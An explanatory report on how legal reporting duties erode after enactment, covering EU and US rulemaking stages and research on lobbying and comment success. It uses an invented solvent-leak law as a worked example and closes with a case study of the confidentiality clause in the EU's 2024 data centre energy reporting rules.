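# How mandatory reporting duties weaken between legislation and implementation

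## What is a reporting duty, and what happens between the law and the first report?

A reporting duty is a legal obligation on a company to give specified information to a regulator, the public or both. Publicly traded companies must give investors quarterly and annual accounts. Factories must report the toxic chemicals they release, and developers of the most capable AI models must now provide documentation or incident reports in the European Union and some US states. Governments have used such duties for more than a century. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, traces their history in the United States from a 1906 law on food labels, through the securities acts of 1933 and 1934, to a 1986 requirement that manufacturers report toxic pollution for each factory and chemical.

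A law that creates a reporting duty rarely includes the form that companies end up filling in. Legislators set the duty, often in a few paragraphs, and officials, committees, experts and judges then decide exactly who must report, what they must report, in what format and by when. This can take years. The final duty is sometimes smaller than the one in the law, partly because of cost, lobbying and litigation.

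### Filing and publishing

Under many reporting duties, a company files data with an authority, and then the company or the authority publishes some or all of it. One step can happen without the other. A European Commission paper on "regulatory reporting" covers only filing, in which private and public organisations provide periodic data to the competent authorities, as EU legislation requires. Fung and colleagues use the term "targeted transparency" for publication rules that give people access to precisely defined, structured facts to further a particular policy aim.

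A regulator can use a confidential report to inspect a site or impose a fine, but investors, neighbours and journalists can use only what is published. A reporting duty can therefore lose its entire public function even if the company still sends the same data to the regulator.

Duties also differ in what triggers them. In a typology for measuring the cost of information obligations, the European Commission (2009) listed notifications of an event, such as an accident that harms the environment, separately from recurring reports, such as annual accounts, and from labels for third parties, such as energy labels. A duty triggered by an event needs more elements than a yearly return. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, identify four, which are an addressee (the body that receives the report), a trigger, a period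 and a consequence for silence, and argue that the duty cannot be enforced if any is missing. The EU's data protection law has a named supervisory authority, a 72-hour deadline and fines. Of the 27 provisions on AI incident reporting that Schwab and colleagues found, however, only three state both a period and a consequence. Where a law leaves such gaps, later instruments have to fill them.

### The stages in the European Union

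The European Commission proposes an EU law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopt it. They can leave details for the Commission to set in two kinds of binding act.

A delegated act supplements or amends the law itself. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016) limits this power to "non-essential elements" and requires the law to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. According to the European Commission's *Implementing acts* page, the Commission consults experts from the member states, then takes public feedback for four weeks, then adopts the act. Parliament and Council generally have two months to object, which they can extend once, according to the Council of the EU. *Article 97* of the AI Act, in its 2026 version, allows an extension of three months. An objection takes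 a majority of all Parliament's members or a qualified majority in the Council. If neither objects, the act enters into force. When the Commission raises a reporting threshold by delegated act, it therefore needs no vote in favour from either legislator.

An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law, so it is well suited to specifying forms and file formats. The Commission usually has to submit the draft to a vote by a committee in which every EU country has a seat, but Parliament cannot veto it.

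The official form, or template, sets what a report contains and in how much detail. For example, the European Banking Authority (EBA) has around 220 templates for banks' reports to their supervisors. According to EBA figures, banks must always file 33% of them. Whether a bank must file the others depends on its activities, its size category, or a threshold such as the amount of its foreign exposures. A threshold is the size, quantity, revenue or computing power above which a duty applies. The smallest and simplest banks face 45,000 data points, about half of the total.

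Guidelines and codes of practice rank below the binding acts and are not binding themselves. The Commission uses guidelines to explain how it reads the law, for instance which events count as incidents. A code of practice is a voluntary text that companies may follow to show that they meet a legal duty. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act relies unusually heavily on codes and technical standards, gives industry a substantial role in shaping both, and still leaves companies considerable discretion over how they comply. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the code for general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products) carries no penalties of its own. Fines apply to breaches of the duties in the Act.

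A code can still supply a part that the law lacks. The Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, and the code adds a staged schedule for the companies that sign it. A binding act can sometimes follow the code. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) traces this path for the Act's duty to mark AI-generated content. The article of the Act that sets this duty names no technique and gives no working definition of its quality criteria. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, helps to draw up a code, and the Commission may then approve it or lay down common rules in an implementing act.

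Whether a rule is in a binding or a voluntary text also affects who can challenge it. Parties can often ask the EU Court of Justice to annul a binding act. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they cannot do this for recommendations or opinions, and the same generally holds for guidelines.

Finally, the reports arrive, often in a central database whose access rules determine who can read them, and the authorities start checking for missing or false ones. By then, legislators may already be revising the duty. An omnibus (an EU law that amends several others at once, often to cut reporting costs) can reopen it to changes at any point, even before the first report is due.

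### The stages in the United States

A federal reporting duty begins with a statute, in which Congress sets the duty and authorizes an agency to write rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 defines a rule as an agency statement "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2005). Binding agency rules have the force of law.

The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) gives the usual order:

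1. The agency drafts a proposed rule. If the draft is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, reviews it first. A rule that makes people provide information also needs this office's permission for the paperwork it creates, so reporting rules face a gate that many other rules do not.
2. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes comments, generally for 30 to 60 days and for 180 or more if the matter is complex. The 1946 act sets no minimum; a presidential order recommends at least 60 days, as Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) explains.
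3. The agency weighs the comments. It may not simply count those for and against. It has to rest the final rule on the record of comments, data and expert opinion, and to answer the major criticisms. Small changes, or a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, can go straight into the final text. Larger ones may call for a second proposal, and the agency can also give up.
4. After another White House review, the agency publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for a major rule. Parts that still await paperwork approval can start later, and in a reporting rule those may be the parts that matter.
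5. Congress can void the rule by a resolution that the president signs (or by overriding a veto). The agency may not reissue a voided rule in the same form unless Congress authorises it.
6. Companies, states or advocacy groups can sue. A court can strike down all or part of a rule, for example because the agency went beyond its statute or did not justify its choice.
7. The agency enforces what is left. It issues guidance on what the rule means, and it can later amend or remove the rule.

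Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program says White House review normally takes no more than 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension. An agency that goes through both reviews and a long comment period can easily need more than a year, and a new administration may take office before it finishes.

### Five ways a duty can shrink

The Solvent Leaks Act is an invented law. It requires every company that stores more than 100 tonnes of industrial solvent to report each quarter how much of each solvent leaked at each of its sites, and it requires the regulator to publish the reports online. Alder, an invented company, stores 300 tonnes in total, with three solvents at each of six sites, so it must report 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 figures a year. The table shows five later changes, each applied separately to the Act as passed.

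| What shrinks | The change | Figures Alder files a year | Figures the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | A rule raises the threshold to 500 tonnes | 0 | 0 |
| What they report | Guidelines exclude leaks that a site's catch basin holds | 72, many now zero | 72, many now zero |
| In how much detail | The template has one line, for the company's total | 4 | 4 |
| When | Reports fall due yearly instead of quarterly | 18 | 18 |
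| Who may read it | A confidentiality clause closes the files to the public | 72 | 0 |

The guidelines don't alter the number of figures, so counting data points misses the change they make. The effects of small changes also multiply. Neither a one-line template nor yearly reporting looks drastic alone, but together they leave Alder with one figure a year. Postponement also belongs under "when". If the first report is delayed by two years, 144 figures are never produced.

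The higher threshold is the harshest change for Alder, but it may be mild for the country as a whole. Suppose 300 of the 400 companies under the Act store less than 500 tonnes each and together hold a tenth of the solvent. Raising the threshold would then exempt three quarters of the companies from reporting, while nine tenths of the solvent would still be reported. Whether that is a good trade depends on where leaks happen, and small sites may leak more.

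These five ways follow closely from how reporting duties work. Fung and colleagues find that disclosure policies share five design features: a purpose, a set of companies that must disclose, a scope, a structure and vehicle for the information, and an enforcement mechanism. The structure includes the measures a company must use and how often it must update them, and the vehicle determines when and where readers see the information. The table has no row for purpose or enforcement, but a change in either can make a duty useless without changing the list of what companies must do.

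### What counts as erosion

Erosion here means a loss, after a law passes, in who must report, what they must report, in how much detail, when, or who may read the reports. The term is neutral, since some losses are sensible. For example, the European Commission pointed to duplicate and obsolete requirements when it proposed trimming reporting in financial services and other fields. Fung and colleagues also write of "gradual erosion", for duties that neither organised users nor any of the reporting companies defend.

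Erosion differs from ordinary specification, which every duty needs. If the Solvent Leaks Act does not define "solvent" and the regulator publishes a list, the regulator is only supplying a missing definition. As a rough test, new text erodes a duty if a company could follow it to the letter and still fall short of the law as enacted. The one-line template erodes the duty by this test, because the Act calls for figures by site and by solvent. The test misses lawful erosion, which can occur when the Act itself lets the regulator raise the reporting threshold. Companies below the new threshold can then stop reporting without breaking the law, leaving fewer companies reporting than the Act first covered.

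Erosion differs from open repeal in that the duty keeps its name but requires less. One European Commission proposal would do both. It would remove reporting obligations on irradiated food and on the noise of outdoor equipment, and make those on radio equipment and cross-border healthcare less frequent. The distinction is less clear when a new threshold exempts a company, because the effect on that company is the same as repeal.

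In plain non-compliance, the text of the rule stays intact, but the company files no report or files false numbers. Inspectors and fines can deal with a missing report, but not with a figure that the rules no longer require. Weak enforcement falls between breaking a rule and weakening its text. It leaves the text unchanged but lowers the expected penalty for not reporting, which depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

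Political scientists use a broader term, policy dismantling, which Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, define as the "cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy". It includes repeal and covers every kind of rule. Their study of EU environmental law coded changes to reporting duties as well as standards, and coded narrower scope separately from laxer settings. It covered only legislative reforms, though they note that dismantling can also happen during implementation and enforcement. Lenschow et al. (2020) urge scholars to look for subtler shifts at those stages. Gravey and Jordan also did not offset cuts in one place against expansions in another. This approach suits reporting duties because one reform can release small companies and add new questions for large ones.

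### A loss compared with what?

Whether a rule looks weaker, unchanged or stronger depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose that before the Solvent Leaks Act, a dozen companies voluntarily published leak figures once a year. The first draft of the bill required monthly reports, but the Act as passed requires quarterly ones. The regulator's final rule also requires quarterly reports, so it is unchanged from the Act. An environmental group that fought for the draft can truthfully say that the final rule requires a third as many reports, and a trade association can truthfully say that hundreds of companies now report four times a year, when most had reported nothing before.

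US officials face the same difficulty when they estimate what a rule costs. They can use a pre-statute baseline, which is the world before the statute, or a post-statute baseline, which assumes the statute is already in place. An estimate using the post-statute baseline includes only what the agency added. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House guidance on such estimates, recommended the pre-statute baseline for rules that largely restate the statute's requirements. A revision proposed in 2023 leaned more towards the post-statute baseline, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023).

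From here on, the baseline for weakening is the law as enacted, unless a passage names another. Legislators voted for the enacted text, whereas a draft is a starting point for negotiation and earlier practice varies from company to company. With this baseline, concessions that companies win before the final vote do not count as weakening, even if they remove most of the bill's substance.

Erosion is harder to detect when the law is vague. If the Solvent Leaks Act had required companies only to report leaks "in appropriate detail", the one-line template would not contradict it, and a comparison with the Act would show no erosion however little the reports contained. For such a vague duty, the useful comparison is with the first official draft of the template or code, or with what the companies published before.

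## Why do reporting duties weaken after a law passes, and how often?

Companies keep lobbying after a bill becomes law. The political scientist Hye Young You examined 76,641 US lobbying reports from 1998 to 2012 that named bills, and 51.3% of them concerned the period after Congress had passed the bill (cited in Libgober and Carpenter 2018, *Lobbying with Lawyers*). By then the lobbying is about lists, thresholds and deadlines, which officials settle with little public attention.

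Scholars disagree about why a reporting duty might shrink after a law passes. The best-known theories imply that the public loses something the legislature meant it to have. In other, innocent explanations, the legislature asked for more than made sense and officials corrected this.

### Costs for a few, benefits for many

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Suppose the Solvent Leaks Act, the invented law from the previous section, costs each of its 400 companies $50,000 a year, or $20 million in all. Suppose also that two million people live near the storage sites and value the leak figures at $15 a year each, or $30 million in all. The duty is worth more than it costs, but hardly any neighbour will spend an evening defending $15 worth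 of information, especially when others might do it instead. Each company has far more at stake. Libgober and Carpenter quote a New York Times report that a law firm charged around $100,000 for a 17-page letter on one financial rule. Two companies that split such a bill get their money back within a year if the letter works.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson similarly argued that opponents of regulation have a strong reason to organise, its beneficiaries have a weak one, and the political system offers many places to object, so "it may seem astonishing that regulation of this sort is ever passed". *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) applied this reasoning to disclosure. Their 2009 chapter *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, in the online edition of their book *Full Disclosure*, adds that legislators tend to pass disclosure laws after a scandal,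 and that support fades as news coverage declines. It also notes that people underuse public data because someone who finds a useful figure seldom thinks of the others it could help.

If this theory is right, a duty should weaken once public attention has moved on, and companies should supply most of the arguments for weakening it. It should weaken less where an organisation represents the readers of the reports or where some of the reporting companies gain from the duty.

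### Officials who depart from the bargain

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in the late 1980s that officials can move a policy away from the bargain legislators struck, because the legislators may be unable to agree to move it back. Suppose one chamber of a legislature wants monthly leak reports and the other wants yearly ones. They pass an Act that lets the regulator choose the interval, on the understanding that it will choose quarterly reports. Under a new head, the regulator chooses half-yearly reports instead. The first chamber would support a bill to restore quarterly reports, but the second votes it down because half-yearly reports are closer to what it originally wanted.

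Legislators who foresee this can write procedures into the law, such as deadlines, hearings and comment periods, which alert their supporters while a rule can still change. On this account, a duty is most at risk when control of the agency changes, the legislature is divided and the law leaves many details undecided.

Officials can also make reporting rules stricter after a law passes. A US law of 1959 requires trade unions to disclose their finances, and for over forty years hardly anyone pressed for changes. In 2003 the labour secretary, Elaine Chao, used existing powers under that law to demand far more detail and to cover smaller unions. According to *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, nonunion business interests supported the change, while some longtime campaigners for more openness inside unions opposed it.

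### Habits that become the standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights law, which bans discrimination but gives little detail on how employers must comply. Employers wrote policies and set up grievance procedures, and their lawyers and personnel managers presented these as legal requirements. Judges then came to accept the procedures as evidence that an employer had complied, often without asking whether they worked.

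Edelman's cases concern employment, but the argument applies fairly easily to reporting. Under the vague version of the Solvent Leaks Act, which asked only for "appropriate detail", Alder and the other companies might file a page each in the first year. Consultants would copy the shortest page that drew no complaint. When the regulator finally wrote a template, it would naturally start from what most companies already filed. The duty would have weakened without lobbying and without any official text becoming weaker. This erosion should be worst where the law is vague, and a researcher who compares draft rules with final ones will miss it.

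### Honest reasons to ask for less

Legislators set reporting duties before anyone has had to comply with them, so the cost may turn out to be higher than expected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US financial reporting after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in 2001 and 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, first estimated the average extra cost of its disclosure requirements at $90,000, and *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* notes that more recent estimates were many times higher. A regulator that finds a duty costs far more than expected has a sound reason to simplify it or exempt small companies. Costs can also fall, since computers have made data cheaper to collect and store, so an honest review of costs will sometimes justify requiring more reporting.

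Protecting trade secrets is another good reason to limit who can read a report, because competitors can read public ones. It doesn't justify ending the duty to file, since a confidentiality clause would protect the secrets while still giving the regulator the figures.

Some reports go unread. Until 2000, union members who wanted to see their union's accounts had to visit a reading room in Washington or a regional office of the Labor Department, or order copies by post and pay by the page. A typical report was well over a hundred pages long and could cost $15 or more. It listed loans, salaries and payments but included little about spending on political action or recruiting, which members cared about more. Few members asked for anything better. An official could fairly conclude either that nobody needed these reports or that a better form and easier access would have attracted some readers.

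US agencies also fear losing in court. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research in which organised interests tended to submit massive comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A cautious agency may drop a contested item rather than risk the whole rule. In 2013, for example, a judge threw out the SEC's rule on oil and mining companies' payments to governments. This pressure is weaker in Europe. *Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) points out that the European Commission has no legal obligation to respond to comments on its draft rules, and so runs no risk of a lawsuit for ignoring one. The Commission's drafts still change a fair amount after companies comment, which suggests that fear of judges is not the main cause of weakening.

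Officials can weaken a rule both for an honest reason and because of pressure, and even a full record may not show which mattered more. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) traces one such case at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The case concerns a price limit rather than a reporting duty, but the record is unusually good. Congress had told the Fed to make sure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable. Fed staff surveyed 131 banks about their costs and proposed a cap of 12 cents per payment, the median cost. The Fed then received about 11,000 comments, Congress held hearings, and a repeal bill nearly passed the Senate. The final cap was about 21 cents, the cost at the 80th percentile of the same survey. However, a cap at the median leaves about half the banks with costs above it, which would have been a fair objection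 even without lobbying.

### Who takes part

Most of the large studies use rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Congress left agencies to write more than 300 rules, and several agencies published logs of their meetings with outsiders, which is rare.

Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, studied the months before the agencies proposed the Volcker rule, a part of the Act that limits banks' trading on their own account and their investments in hedge funds. A council of regulators had received roughly 8,000 letters. Of these, 7,316 (91%) were nearly identical form letters organised by advocacy groups, and another 515 were citizens' own letters. Many of these citizens were furious with the banks, but their letters showed little understanding of the disputed terms. Only about 200 letters came from everyone else,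 including the financial industry, whose letters were carefully researched.

The meeting logs of five agencies were even more lopsided, with financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounting for about 93% of the contacts on the rule. Krawiec measured only attempts to influence the rule, not whether they worked.

Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (draft, July 2024) examined 264,709 comments on 239 Dodd-Frank rulemakings at seven agencies between 2010 and 2018 in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations with available data on wealth or political spending, and compared these organisations with similar ones that did not comment. Twelve per cent of commercial banks commented, compared with 2% of credit unions (non-profit banks) and 0.2% of other non-profits. Money also mattered within each type. Non-profits that commented had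 average assets of about $98 million, compared with about $9 million for those that did not.

European consultations look much the same. *Shaping EU agencies' rulemaking* (Joosen, Haverland and de Bruijn, 2022) covers 203 consultations by the EU's aviation safety agency from 2007 to 2017. Groups speaking for diffuse interests, such as less noise or better access for disabled passengers, made 0.04% of the 26,468 attempts to change a rule, or about ten in eleven years. Businesses made about half.

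### Whose requests succeed

Carpenter and colleagues measured commenters' success by looking for runs of ten or more words that appear in an organisation's comment and in the final rule but not in the proposal. By this measure, wealthier companies got more of their text into final rules. Most of their advantage seems to come from expertise, since each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more matching words in the rule. Campaign donations and spending on lobbyists explained little of it. For non-profits, the link between wealth and success was less clear.

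The measure can raise a bank's score even when the agency rejects its objection, because the "final rule" includes the preamble, in which the agency explains its decisions and may quote critics at length. The researchers checked the highest-scoring comments by hand and found that agencies had taken the arguments seriously and had often made real changes. In one example, the SEC weakened a rule when the rating agency Standard & Poor's asked it to drop a requirement that raters keep track of whether debts are paid off, particularly after a rating has been withdrawn. The SEC also strengthened a rule at the request of Occupy the SEC, a group of activists, by extending limits on banks' own investments to those of their top employees, which closed a loophole.

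Libgober read 215 letters from publicly traded companies on Federal Reserve rules, rather than relying on word-matching, and recorded what happened to the first three requests in each. About three quarters of the letters won at least a partial concession, but only 11 (5%) had all three requests granted in full. Some companies asked for changes that would weaken a duty, such as later start dates, exemptions for themselves, or vaguer definitions that left more to later negotiation with the regulator.

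The aviation agency answers each comment separately with a standard verdict, so Joosen and colleagues could count successes directly. The agency accepted 35% of the attempts, including 39% of those by businesses and 42% of those by national regulators. Groups for diffuse interests succeeded in 19%, or roughly two of about ten attempts. Businesses accounted for 54% of all accepted changes, mainly because they asked for so many. When the researchers checked 100 accepted comments against the final rules, they found the promised change in 88.

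Logeart's study, a preliminary draft, is the closest European match to the Dodd-Frank studies. It covers 482 European Commission regulations from 2015 to 2023, including delegated and implementing acts, and 129,153 comments. The Commission publishes each draft regulation before it adopts the final text, so researchers can compare the two versions. On average, 10.69% of the binding text changed, and 62 regulations did not change. Logeart could trace only about a tenth of the changes to a particular comment. The rest may have come from meetings, national governments or reconsideration inside the Commission.

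Logeart also read a sample of the successful comments. Many had led to exemptions for the commenter's own sector, and some had delayed a rule by up to ten years.

When Logeart had a language model judge whether the Commission had done what each comment asked, environmental organisations succeeded 21% of the time, business associations 15% and companies 12%. A word-matching test put business associations ahead instead. The number of comments made a larger difference than the success rate, as it did in aviation. Excluding comments from citizens and anonymous writers, companies and their associations sent about 65%, and environmental organisations sent 2%. Among otherwise similar comments, the odds of success were also 22 to 29% higher if the organisation had met senior Commission officials before the rule was adopted.

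### Before the proposal

All these measures of success start with a published draft, so they miss anything companies gained while officials were still writing it. Stock prices can reflect those earlier gains. If a new rule is more lenient on a bank than traders expected, the bank's share price should rise within minutes of the announcement, whatever the reason for the leniency.

Libgober and Carpenter studied Federal Reserve rules under Dodd-Frank. Banks that commented on the rules did better than banks that didn't, and they estimated the total difference at $3.2 billion to $7 billion. But banks that comment are larger and better connected, so they might have done better anyway.

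For the 2020 study, Libgober therefore matched each company with the competitors most like it in size, political spending and number of lawyers in senior posts. The study used 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones whose announcement times were known to the minute. Companies that had met Fed staff before a proposal gained more than $4 billion in the half hour after its announcement. Their closest competitors also gained, but less. Companies that commented did no better after the final rule than their closest competitors, though they did better than the wider group of companies. Part of the 2018 figure therefore probably reflects the kind of bank that comments rather than the effect of commenting. The study also cannot prove that the meetings caused the gains, and Libgober advises caution on this point.

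Libgober's explanation is that officials have the most freedom at the start. In the debit card case, the staff settled early on a fixed price cap. Several of the Fed's governors questioned that choice, but the final rule kept the cap and changed only the amount. Companies that get early meetings can talk to the people who make such choices, while comments arrive later and often go first to junior lawyers, who sort them by theme. For a reporting duty, the equivalent early choice might be whether the form asks for figures for each site or a company total. A company that wins that argument before the proposal appears has no need to ask for a change afterwards, so comparing the draft with the final rule will not show the loss.

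Comparing a proposed rule with the final one can also overstate weakening. Libgober and Carpenter note that an agency may propose a harsher rule than it wants so that it can appear to compromise. The final rule might then match the statute exactly and still look weakened.

### How often duties shrink, and when they grow

None of these studies shows how often reporting duties weaken. They measure changes in the wording of rules, which are a poor guide to how much information is lost. Raising the threshold in the Solvent Leaks Act from 100 to 500 tonnes changes a single number, yet in the earlier example it exempted three quarters of the companies from reporting. Conversely, a regulator could rewrite a tenth of the text to tidy up definitions without losing any information. Few of the rules studied are specifically about reporting. Most of the evidence comes from financial and aviation rules,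 which regulate conduct as much as disclosure, and Logeart's regulations range from car emissions to household appliances.

Fung and colleagues compare disclosure policies specifically. *Full Disclosure* covers eighteen policies, and its chapter *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* charts the fifteen American ones by their sources of political support. The chapter also examines whether each policy improved in how much of the problem it covered, how accurate the information was, and how many people used it. The table lists the policies whose progress the chapter describes most clearly.

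| Disclosure policy | Improvement since enactment | Who wanted more disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances | All three respects | Pension funds and other large investors; some companies |
| Mortgage lending | All three respects | Community groups; a few banks with a good record in poorer areas |
| School performance | All three respects | Parents, mostly unorganised |
| Nutrition labels | Some respects | Health and consumer groups; food makers that preferred one national standard |
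| Toxic releases | Some respects | Environmental groups; companies that had already cut pollution |
| Campaign donations | Some respects | Interest groups of left and right; almost no candidates |
| Workplace chemical hazards | Little | Manufacturers that feared liability |
| Union finances | Little | Hardly anyone before 2003 |

The pattern mostly fits the theory of concentrated costs. Duties improved when organised readers pushed for them or when the reporting companies began to disagree, and improved most when both happened. School reports are an exception, because parents are scattered and had few organisations to speak for them. But most schools are public bodies, and a government may find it easier to demand more from its own institutions than from companies.

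A duty can show "little improvement" without weakening. The union duty stayed as narrow as Congress had made it in 1959 for four decades, and then a new administration expanded it. Several of the weaknesses that the chapter lists, such as the short list of chemicals in the first toxic release law and the exemption of restaurants from nutrition labels, were concessions that companies won before the final vote, so they do not count as losses here. The sample is also small, and it covers policies that were still in effect, or at least well known, when the chapter was written. It was therefore less likely to include a duty that officials had quietly emptied of content.

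Even so, the cases show how companies can come to want more reporting. In 2002, when accounting scandals had made investors nervous, Coca-Cola announced that it would count executives' stock options as an expense. This lowered its reported profits but made its accounts more credible, and it gave the company a reason to want its competitors to do the same. Other companies followed, and in 2006 the SEC required full disclosure of executive pay, which shareholder groups had demanded for years with little effect. Companies that already report can also dislike exemptions for others. Some of the largest food companies, for example, pushed to extend nutrition labels to sectors the law had left out.

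A disclosure law can also get stronger when the people it exposes have no political influence. Washington State's rules on telling the public where released sex offenders live burdened a small group, as corporate reporting duties do. But this group had almost no political allies, while worried residents had plenty. The state legislature strengthened the rules in six separate years between 1994 and 2005.

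US financial disclosure has grown over a much longer period, as Fung and colleagues recount. The original laws of 1933 and 1934 left out railroad stocks and all shares already on the market. After a wave of mergers in the 1960s, Congress required disclosure of cash offers that would change the ownership of more than 10% of a company's stock, and two years later lowered the threshold to 5%. By then, large investors had become powerful enough to overcome objections from companies and accounting firms.

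But the growth was slow and usually took a crash or a scandal. The SEC received the power to set uniform accounting standards in 1934 and left the job to the accounting profession. Until 1963, companies did not have to disclose which accounting methods they used. A stronger standard-setting body, with wider representation and a larger staff, came only after the Dow Jones average fell 35% in 1969 and 1970 and investors began to leave the market.

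## What happened to energy reporting duties in Europe and the United States?

Data centres used 68 terawatt-hours of electricity in the EU in 2024. Projections put the figure at 114 by 2030 (Mereu, 2026, *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*). In September 2023 the EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive to require larger data centres to report their energy and water use. Six months later the European Commission adopted the detailed rules, with a clause that keeps each site's figures secret. Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope had proposed that clause. The first draft and the final rules are both public, so anyone can compare them.

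### Two routes to the public

EU member states must write a directive's duties into national law. Article 12 of the directive gives the public access to the data in two ways. First, each country must make owners and operators publish information about their sites, including each site's owner, operator, municipality and data traffic, and its performance indicators for energy, waste heat, water and renewable power. Operators may withhold whatever EU or national law protects as a trade or business secret. Second, the Commission runs a European database and publishes its contents in aggregated form, by country and for the EU as a whole.

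Someone who lives next to a data centre and wants to know how much water it uses needs the first route, because a national total doesn't show the figure for a single site.

The rules cover sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT equipment. Running constantly at full power, 500 kilowatts of equipment uses about 4.4 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 1,200 homes.

### How a confidentiality clause got into the rules

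The European Commission published its first draft of the delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), for comment on 11 December 2023. Under the draft, each member state would see every figure from the sites on its territory, the Commission would see all figures, and the public would see aggregated figures. The draft had no paragraph on confidentiality. Its preamble described the database as holding information "made public by the reporting data centres", so the Commission seems to have assumed that operators would publish the same figures themselves.

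Comments closed on 15 January 2024. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation for the journalism network Investigate Europe, found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had proposed the same new article in their comments. It classed all information on individual data centres as commercially confidential, so that nobody could obtain it through a freedom of information request. The final rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (European Commission, 2024), were adopted on 14 March 2024 and included the proposed text almost word for word as Article 5(5).

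| Text | Wording | What the public can learn about one site |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, September 2023 | Operators must "make publicly available" the listed information | Everything on the list except trade secrets |
| Draft rules, December 2023 | Database contents "made public in an aggregated manner" | Nothing from the database, unless an authority releases it on request |
| Adopted rules, March 2024 | Authorities "shall keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres" | Nothing from the database, even on request |
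| Draft amendment, March 2026 | The same, "With the exception of the information that is part of the label" | What appears on the label |

The second sentence of Article 5(5) classes site data as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners", which is a ground for refusing requests under the EU's laws on access to documents and to environmental information. Before that, if a journalist had asked a ministry for one site's water use, officials would have had to consider whether the number was really confidential. Now they can cite Article 5(5) to refuse. Schmidt and Joyner also obtained an email from early 2025 in which a senior Commission figure reminded national authorities that they were obliged to keep the site data confidential.

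The December draft would also have required colocation operators, who rent out space to customers with their own servers, to "gather, publish, and communicate" their data. The adopted article requires them only to communicate it. The preamble still includes a line that each operator should publish a separate set of figures for every site, but the preamble is not binding.

Operators won some concessions, but not on the first deadline. The draft gave colocation operators until May 2026 to report, and the adopted text brought this forward to 15 September 2024 for all operators. In exchange, operators could leave out some indicators in the first round if they had technical reasons.

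This change is unusually easy to trace. In the study of Commission regulations discussed earlier, Logeart could connect only about a tenth of changes to a particular comment. Here, two commenters submitted the same wording, and the Commission then adopted it almost word for word. An EU official told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission had received many comments on the topic, so others may also have asked for secrecy.

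Neither Parliament nor the Council objected within the two months allowed. The European Commission's rules appeared in the Official Journal on 17 May 2024 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024).

By the rough test from the first section, Article 5(5) and the missing verb erode the duty. An operator can comply fully with the 2024 rules by filing its figures with the database and publishing nothing, although the directive calls for publication. The loss varies by country, however, because a delegated act cannot cancel the directive. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), an industry body, finds the two approaches "hard to reconcile" and notes that publication by site depends on how each member state writes the directive into its own law. A country could therefore still make operators publish figures that its own ministry must refuse to release on request.

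### The reasons for secrecy

According to Schmidt and Joyner, the Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal. That is partly true. The December draft would have kept each site's figures off the database's public pages, but it did not bar their release on request, and it assumed that operators would make them public. Both points changed after the consultation.

The preamble to the adopted rules gives two reasons for keeping the reported data confidential. The directive protects trade secrets, and it calls for a database that is public at an aggregated level. These reasons don't justify keeping all the reported data confidential. The first covers only information that some law already protects, and the second concerns what the database displays, so neither makes a site's water use a trade secret.

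Sources close to the matter gave Schmidt and Joyner a more practical reason. Commission officials worried that if each site's figures became public, operators might stop reporting despite their legal obligation. A regulator with little power to punish operators for not reporting has reason to worry about this, and may prefer confidential data to no data.

There is also a fair commercial argument for keeping some figures confidential. A colocation operator sells space and power, so a competitor who knew both its installed capacity and its actual electricity use could estimate how much it had left to sell. The argument is much weaker for figures on water or waste heat, and it hardly applies to a data centre that serves only its owner.

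Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, and in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty giving the public a right to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause "clearly in violation". Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected that the clause presumes all information deserves protection, when officials should decide case by case.

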